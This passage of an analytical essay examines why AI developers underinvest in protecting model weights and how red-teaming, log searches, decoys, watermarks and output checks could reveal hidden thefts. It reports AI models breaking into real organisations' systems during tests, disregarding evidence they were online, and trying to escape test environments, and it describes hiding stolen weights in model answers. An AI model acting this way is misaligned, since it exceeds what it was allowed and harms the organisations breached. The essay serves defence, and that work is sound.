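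Competition increases what a developer loses by adopting security controls. Brundage estimated in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. If a developer with a three-month lead adopts controls that delay its next model by a month, it loses a third of that lead. The delay may harm society much less than it harms the developer, because customers can use the rival's model in the meantime. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget. Everyone might be safer if all developers spent this much, but any developer that did so alone would fall behind.

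Even a company willing to pay might not be able to buy the highest levels of security yet. Ladish cites RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research could take five years. Rosen wants the US government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and expertise, according to Mehta.

Difficulty is a good explanation for why AI developers haven't reached SL5, but a poor one for why they fall short of SL3, which shouldn't require years of new research. Ladish expected the companies' existing incentives to be enough to get them to SL3, and perhaps to get some of them to SL4.

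### What is a stolen model worth?

A developer could also have modest security because it has little worth stealing. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick overview of thieves' motives, Banerjee doubts that most thieves would profit. A state such as Russia couldn't undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the computers and the scale. The weights would reveal the model's architecture but few of the methods used to make it. Other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee is unsure, since the best freely downloadable models may be only a couple of months behind.

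He sees more value in other uses, such as mass surveillance or weapons development with the model's safeguards removed. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would be worth the most. If a model made its developer's research five times as fast, a country that was behind could steal it, speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the leader.

How much security is enough depends heavily on the disputed value of the weights. In the planner's example, the best choice is level 3 if a theft causes $10 billion of damage and level 1 if it causes $100 million. Misjudging the value of the weights by that factor of 100 shifts the choice as far as overlooking 99 of every 100 thefts. If a released model really is worth little to a thief, moderate protection may be correct, and there would be no shortfall in security to explain.

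Developers who reasoned this way would guard their unreleased models much more strictly than the ones they sell. Anthropic revealed in its August report that it was using an unreleased model, Model 2, internally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and complains that Anthropic still relies on ASL-3 protections, the third step on the company's scale of safeguards. This counts against low value as the main explanation, although Anthropic could be restricting access to Model 2 in ways it doesn't publish.

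### The case that better protection is feasible

Brundage uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who believe that AI companies can't keep out capable states, or could do so only by slowing research so much that it wouldn't be worthwhile. He agrees with them on a lot, including that a company can't stop employees from carrying ideas out in their heads and can't adopt measures that halve the speed of its research or drive its researchers to a competitor.

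He thinks weights are different because they are large and almost nobody, including most researchers, needs direct access to them. A model with a trillion stored numbers takes up a few terabytes. A data centre can therefore let questions and answers through while limiting how fast anything else leaves. If a thief could smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day, stealing two terabytes would take 200 days.

In Brundage's sketch of a secure data centre, several people have to approve any transfer of weights. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only approved types of data. Guards watch anyone who goes near the chips, and well-funded testers keep trying to break in.

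He supports this with two precedents. Countries have kept nuclear weapons from thieves for decades while keeping them ready for use. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities protect secret keys that would be worth billions to a criminal, and the internet depends on those keys every day.

The nuclear comparison helps more on cost than on evidence, because a developer might not notice a copied file the way guards would notice a missing warhead. Keys are more like weights because they too can be copied unnoticed, and the theft of Microsoft's signing key is a warning. But that key was two years past its planned retirement, and Brundage is talking about keys that get the best protection available.

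He also argues that some weights will be worth the trouble, because companies will spend billions training some models and others will handle very sensitive work. Distillation won't always give a thief everything the original has. Governments and philanthropists could reduce the cost for everyone by paying for shared tools. His main candidates are free software that lets staff use a model without direct access to its weights, and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. In early 2025, confidential computing did not yet work at the scale of leading models.

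These proposals would help mainly if cost and competition are the obstacles. If they made strong protection cheap and developers still didn't use it, mistaken beliefs about theft would be a much more likely explanation for weak security.

### What Anthropic promises, and how that has changed

Anthropic has announced that it couldn't stop a state attacker, so it isn't simply ignorant of its shortfall. A company that judged its safety by its record would have little reason to make that announcement. But Anthropic's executives could still underestimate how likely a state is to try, or to have already succeeded, and so put off fixing the problem.

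Anthropic ties its security goals to what its models can do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. It recommends the same for models that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. These goals don't depend on how many thefts anyone has discovered, so finding few or no thefts can't lower them directly.

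But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to following them on its own. For the biological threat, the company itself plans protections at least as strong as its current ones. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects and complete logs of all critical development work.

In August, Anthropic judged that its models couldn't yet replace its researchers. In one of its tests, a model has to find the causes of problems that staff had already solved. According to Zvi, the reported score was 62.8 per cent, while the company thinks a model able to replace the researchers would score about 85. SL4 may take years to build, so a developer that waited for a score of 85 per cent before starting would probably be too late.

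The policy has also become looser in several ways, which its own change log records.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ASL-3 no longer prescribes detailed security measures, only the result they should achieve | Flexibility as understanding improves |
| May 2025 | Anthropic removes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop | The dangers in question depend little on theft by employees |
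| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever competitors do | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace |

Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From then on, it excluded anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights, or the right to request such access. RAND's SL3 covers an insider with good access, so after the change a developer could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

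Some critics doubt that Anthropic met even the looser standard. It still promised to protect against corporate spies, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these include spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Claude. Anthropic could reply that people with access to those machines count as insiders, whom its standard doesn't cover.

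In the change log, Anthropic never gives a lack of thefts as a reason. This is only weak evidence against biased learning, because no company would admit to that reason in a safety policy. Anthropic made the May 2025 change partly because it judged that the few employees able to steal a model add little to the risk. It might have judged differently if it had caught one of them stealing a model the month before.

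The change of February 2026 is better evidence for competition as the explanation. Anthropic calls the difficulty a "collective action problem" and promises to do more if its rivals do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match their precautions, delaying its own models until it has. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. One would expect these promises from a company that fears losing ground. They may rarely apply, since Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold.

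Other developers promise less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company looking worse than the rest. The scores cover written promises about many kinds of risk, and a company's actual security could be better or worse than its policy.

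Missing feedback could keep a developer's security target low even if something else lowered it. Suppose competition pushes a developer to release a model quickly, so it stops requiring protection against insiders. The developer will have to reconsider if it later catches an employee stealing the weights, but if the theft goes unnoticed, the lower standard will appear to have done no harm and may never be raised again.

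### What happened after the incidents of 2026

If executives underestimate a danger because they see no failures, discovering one should lead them to add security. Anthropic did so after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It also built software that ends a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to check before every test that the model is sealed in. The company wrote that the need for better defences was "even higher than we previously believed", which comes close to saying that it had underestimated a danger until something went wrong.

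But Anthropic had begun most of its work on protecting weights in early April, more than three months before it discovered those break-ins. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new product features. It also reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says it did this because its new model, Mythos, was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and because its own use of AI agents was outgrowing its defences.

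This is the best evidence against biased learning at Anthropic, because a company that learned only from its own losses would have waited. Anthropic gave this account after an embarrassing summer, so it had a motive to stress its foresight. But moving 150 engineers is expensive, and hard to explain if Anthropic's leaders thought theft was unlikely.

The April effort overlooked the tests in which the break-ins happened. US Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic had prepared for thieves because it could imagine them, but it learned of the problem with its tests only through OpenAI's accident.

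An undetected failure has already made one of Anthropic's risk estimates too low. In February 2026, the company rated the danger that its models would help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it then found that contractors had been using its models without the usual biological filters for almost a year, and raised the February rating to low. Nobody stole weights, but a hidden theft could likewise make an estimate of weight security too optimistic.

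Recent hiring is harder to interpret. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a November Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees, so it is taking some action against insider threats even though its standard excludes sophisticated insiders.

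Some of these steps came too early to be a response to the incidents of 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI hired an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years to run its corporate security, and Anthropic set up a national security advisory council the same year. The companies may be reacting to more visible spying. Constantin's examples include a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir.

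Publicity could also explain why security rises after a discovery. Once the summer's break-ins were public, OpenAI and Anthropic needed to reassure customers and politicians, and Anthropic was about to sell shares on the stock market. Executives would have had good reason to announce new safeguards even if their view of the danger hadn't changed.

To distinguish the effect of learning from that of publicity, researchers would need to study failures that a company discovered long before the public did. If executives learn from failures, security should improve after the company discovers one. If they care mainly about reputation, security should improve when the failure becomes public, or when they expect it to.

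In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to several of its models, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web, it contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the gap the same day, although the public report did not come out until August. So the company responded without public pressure, but the case is limited evidence because any company would at least close a known hole.

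The other case is the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's staff forum. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board, written before the break-in became public, suggests that discovering it was not enough to fix the problem. But he was one employee with strong views, and a fairer test would compare OpenAI's security spending before the discovery, during the fifteen months of secrecy and after the news came out.

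## What could supply the missing feedback?

A developer can find out whether its security works without waiting for a theft. It can invite people to attack its systems, search old records for intruders, set traps, and ask governments and rivals what they have seen. Some of these methods would reveal very little about a state that steals model weights and keeps quiet.

### Inviting an attack

In a red-team exercise, a company authorises people to attack its systems to find out whether a real attack would succeed. The company learns the result even if it doesn't notice the testers.

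Suppose a developer considers it equally likely that its security is weak or strong. Testers would succeed 80 per cent of the time against weak security and 20 per cent of the time against strong security. If they get in, Bayes' rule gives:

P(weak, given a successful attack) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

If the attackers fail, the chance that security is weak falls to 20 per cent. Three years with no known theft would lower the chance only to 48 per cent at a developer that detects a tenth of thefts. That developer would need about 49 years with no known theft to learn as much as it learns from one failed attack.

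This assumes that the testers are about as good as the thieves. Real testers obey the law, avoid doing damage and usually have to finish within weeks, so they can't threaten an engineer's family or wait years for a recruit to be promoted. The table uses invented success rates to compare real testers with testers who are as good as the thieves.

| Testers | Success against weak security | Success against strong security | Chance of weak security if they succeed | Chance of weak security if they fail |
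|---|---|---|---|---|
| As capable as the thief | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Much less capable | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

If testers less capable than a state get in, the developer should be very worried. If they fail, the developer has learned little about whether a state could get in, and a run of failed break-ins could become another misleading clean record. Repeating the exercise adds little if the testers fail for the same reason each time.

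Exercises can also measure the detection probability, d, which a developer can't work out from its own record. Suppose testers copy a large dummy file out of the network in ten separate exercises and the security team notices three of them. The best estimate of d is 30 per cent, although the true figure could plausibly be from 7 to 65 per cent. If the team notices none, d is probably below 26 per cent. These estimates are rough, and d will be lower for spies who hide better than the testers. But they would be enough to cast doubt on a planner's assumption that the company discovers every theft. Mandiant recommends a related measurement, the time a security team takes to detect testers and respond.

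*AI Security Priorities* ranks standards for top-level red-teaming, matched to realistic attackers, second among its projects for cost-effectiveness. More than 20 leaders and experts helped with the ranking. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such red-teaming and could profit from the recommendation. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

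### The break-in at OpenAI

The security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI on 25 July, and the break-in became public in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that it was part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes pay outsiders who find and report flaws.

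Hacktron says in CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) that it went from its first discovery to OpenAI's internal code in less than 72 hours. According to the fullest report, Bradbury's *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026), the three researchers avoided looking at sensitive information and proved their access by proposing a harmless change to the code from an employee's account. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after they reported it and paid them $6,500.

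A team of three working for three days is closer in size to RAND's SL2 attacker (one capable person with several weeks) than to the ten professionals of SL3. But the team had already spent a few months looking for flaws at AI companies, and it had help from a powerful AI model.

An attacker reaching the code is only weak evidence that the weights are poorly protected. Suppose an attack like this would reach the code at 90 per cent of developers with poorly protected weights and 60 per cent of those with well-protected weights. A successful attack would then raise the probability that a developer's weights are poorly protected from, say, 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

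The case also suggests that test results go out of date quickly. According to Bradbury, the researchers couldn't build a reliable attack with one Claude model but did so overnight after Anthropic released a better one. If OpenAI had hired them shortly before that release, it might have received a reassuring report.

OpenAI's quick repair is good evidence that it fixes flaws once somebody points them out, but not that it changed its view of how many other flaws exist or spent more on finding them. A bug-hunting programme reveals only what honest people choose to report. A spy who found the same flaw would have kept it secret, so after fixing one, a company should check whether anyone had already used it.

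### Searching for old intrusions

A later search can find an intruder whom the original alarms missed, because investigators have better tools or know what to look for. For example, Anthropic searched its hacking tests and found three break-ins it had missed.

The search can cover only the period for which the developer has records. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 18 per cent chance that somebody stole its weights without being noticed during the past two years, and that the theft is equally likely to have happened on any day. If it keeps logs for 90 days, even a perfect search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 16 per cent. If it has two years of logs, a search that would detect only half of all thefts and finds nothing lowers the chance to about 10 per cent.

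Companies should therefore keep logs for longer than intruders usually stay, which in the BRICKSTORM cases was more than a year. Mandiant also advises companies to send logs to a central store immediately, so that an intruder who wipes one machine doesn't destroy the evidence. It suggests setting up an alert for logs that stop unexpectedly and regularly checking that important machines are producing logs. A company could easily overlook a machine that records nothing, because that machine raises no alarms.

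Developers can test new monitoring on old incidents. Anthropic tried several of its newer safeguards on past break-ins by its models and found that its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The safeguards it uses when Claude writes software unsupervised would have stopped two of the three main incidents. This is an easy way to estimate d, but the estimate will probably be too high, because the test contains only incidents that somebody eventually discovered, and engineers may have designed some of the safeguards with those incidents in mind.

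Anthropic started its search because of an accident at OpenAI. A company that waits for such an event may search only after it has deleted the relevant logs. Mandiant recommends making these searches routine, which would mean companies search even when they don't suspect a problem.

### Decoys, hidden marks and checks on outgoing data

A decoy is a file that looks valuable but that no employee has any reason to open. A developer could place fake model weights on a server and investigate whenever anyone accesses them. Ordinary work should cause few false alarms, and the decoy can reveal attempts that would have failed anyway. This helps a developer with no known thefts tell whether its defences are good or nobody has tried to steal from it. But an untouched decoy is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since an insider may know where the real weights are.

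Hidden marks help a developer identify a stolen model after it turns up. The developer makes small changes to the weights that it can recognise later but that don't noticeably affect the model. If each copy has a different mark, the mark also shows which copy leaked. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three defences and found marks the most promising, calling them "both effective and cheap". It describes the marks as reasonably robust, but a thief might still sometimes remove one.

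Marks would be most useful in a case like the Mistral leak, where several customers might have had copies. They don't help if a state runs the model in private, because the developer has to examine the suspect weights to find the mark. So marks make a developer surer about a theft that has already been discovered, but they do little to reveal hidden ones.

Checks on outgoing data can catch a theft in progress. Rinberg and colleagues study a thief who has taken control of a computer that answers customers' questions and hides pieces of the weights in the answers. Their defence uses a second, trusted computer to work out what each answer should have been. A model picks its words partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. Using the same seed, the trusted computer should be able to reproduce an unaltered answer almost exactly, so an altered one will tend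 to stand out.

In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited a thief to using less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a theft that would have taken about a day would then take more than 200 days. They give the false alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the higher rate and 100 at the lower, and a security team facing 10,000 false alarms may start to ignore them.

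Slowing a theft down gives other defences more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance, p, of detecting the thief each day. The chance of detection over T days is then

1 − (1 − p)^T

If the daily chance of detection, p, is 1 per cent, a one-day theft has a 1 per cent chance of being detected and a 200-day theft has an 87 per cent chance. Assuming a constant daily chance is optimistic when the thieves are spies, since a thief who has escaped notice for 100 days is probably good at hiding. If half of the thieves are undetectable by the monitoring, the chance of detecting a 200-day theft falls to 43 per cent.

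The method covers only the answers a model sends to users, so it wouldn't detect an employee walking out with a drive or an intruder copying a backup from another building. Unlike most security measures, though, it also catches faults in the software and hardware that run the model, so engineers would get some benefit from it even in years without an attempted theft. Executives may be less inclined to cut a control that regularly finds bugs.

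### Warnings and shared reports

Outsiders already give companies much of their feedback, such as the tip that exposed Linwei Ding at Google. A government's spies may see stolen weights where no developer can look. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends that governments share secret threat information with AI companies.

A warning from an intelligence agency would be strong evidence of theft, but silence is harder to interpret because the agency may be protecting its source. Silence would mean more if the agency had agreed in advance when it would warn a developer. The agency could also tell all developers that it knew of at least one theft without naming the victim, which would reveal less about its source.

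Developers can also learn from one another. Suppose a thief robs ten companies with the same tools, and each company has a 10 per cent chance of noticing. On average, one finds out. If any company that notices tells the others what to look for, and their searches succeed half the time, the average rises to almost four. Sharing would help much less against a thief who uses new tools for each victim.

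The incidents of 2026 are unusually good evidence that sharing changes what companies do. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to search its own tests. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered three outside companies' systems during a test. Slashdot reports that Google learned of this from Irregular, which ran the test. Both Anthropic and Google might have remained unaware for longer if no one outside had prompted them.

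Voluntary reporting misses incidents that companies choose not to disclose. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents also hacked a German website in May and that the company declined to disclose it. If OpenAI learned of the hack soon after it happened, announcing it then might have led Anthropic to start searching weeks earlier.

*AI Security Priorities* ranks sharing incidents and other security information second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Aviation is a natural model because pilots and airlines report near misses as well as crashes. But a pilot who narrowly avoids another plane usually knows it, while a developer may not know that a thief came close or even succeeded. Developers also have to be careful about who reads their reports, because describing how they caught one thief could help another.

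A legal duty to report has the same limit, because companies can't report thefts they haven't discovered. Suppose companies disclose a fifth of the thefts they discover, and a new law makes them disclose every one. The share of all thefts that becomes public would rise from 10 to 50 per cent if companies discover half of them, but only from 2 to 10 per cent if they discover a tenth.

Such a law could even discourage companies from looking for thefts. A developer that finds one would face bad publicity and perhaps a fine, while one that keeps poor logs would have nothing to report. Legislators could avoid this by regulating things that a company can't fail to notice, such as by requiring developers to keep logs for two years, hold regular red-team exercises and tell a regulator how many of the simulated attacks they detected.

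### Letting outsiders investigate

Companies may interpret their own incidents too kindly. In July, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a flaw in the models' behaviour, because the models had mostly treated the real systems as part of a simulation. After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded much evidence that they were on the real internet, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. Google gave a similarly mild account of Gemini's break-ins. Slashdot quotes Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety organisation, as calling that account too hasty.

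Under an agreement with Anthropic, the independent organisation METR is to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff are allowed to give it confidential information. Preparing for the investigation brought the fourth break-in to light before METR had begun. But METR is to study how the models behaved, which won't reveal whether anyone has copied their weights.

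METR's other recent work shows how much the terms of access can vary. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026). They looked mostly at the week of the Hugging Face break-in. The later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of its internal investigation were out of scope, although these would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI can detect an intruder.

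A company can also control what investigators publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from that assessment, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the missing evidence mattered.

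An investigation of weight security would need at least as much secrecy, since a public list of weaknesses would help thieves. They could use even a published detection rate to choose which developer to rob. Investigators might therefore have to give the details only to the company's board or a regulator. That could still improve decisions, provided the recipients can overrule executives who want to save money.

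### Planning for an attacker

A developer doesn't need a record of thefts if it bases its security on what a likely attacker could do. The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that Faisal describes took this approach, so both companies can learn from the reviews that their security falls short, whether or not anyone has stolen from them.

This kind of planning can apparently change decisions, since Anthropic moved engineers into security in April partly because it expected stronger attackers.

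The weak point is the estimate of how likely each attacker is to try. In the invented planner's example, each level of security costs $23 million a year and cuts thefts tenfold, so level 3 is best if there would be one theft a year without security. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the planner should have chosen a different level, but overestimating and underestimating aren't equally expensive.

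| True number of thefts a year without security | Best level | Yearly total at the best level | Yearly total at level 3 | Price of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | $56 million | $70 million | $14 million |
| 1 | 3 | $79 million | $79 million | None |
| 10 | 4 | $102 million | $169 million | $67 million |

The totals include both the cost of security and expected losses. Underestimating the threat costs almost five times as much as overestimating it, so a planner who is unsure should aim higher. If all three rows are equally likely, the best choice is a little over level 3.5. This depends on the formula's assumption that one more level always helps. If no security a company can afford would stop the most capable states, spending more because they might attack would be a waste.

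Years without a known theft can still lower the estimate if executives take them as a sign that no state is interested. Executives could guard against this by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify lowering it. An intelligence assessment or a series of failed attacks by very capable testers might qualify. Another year without a known theft would count only as much as the company's measured detection rate warranted.
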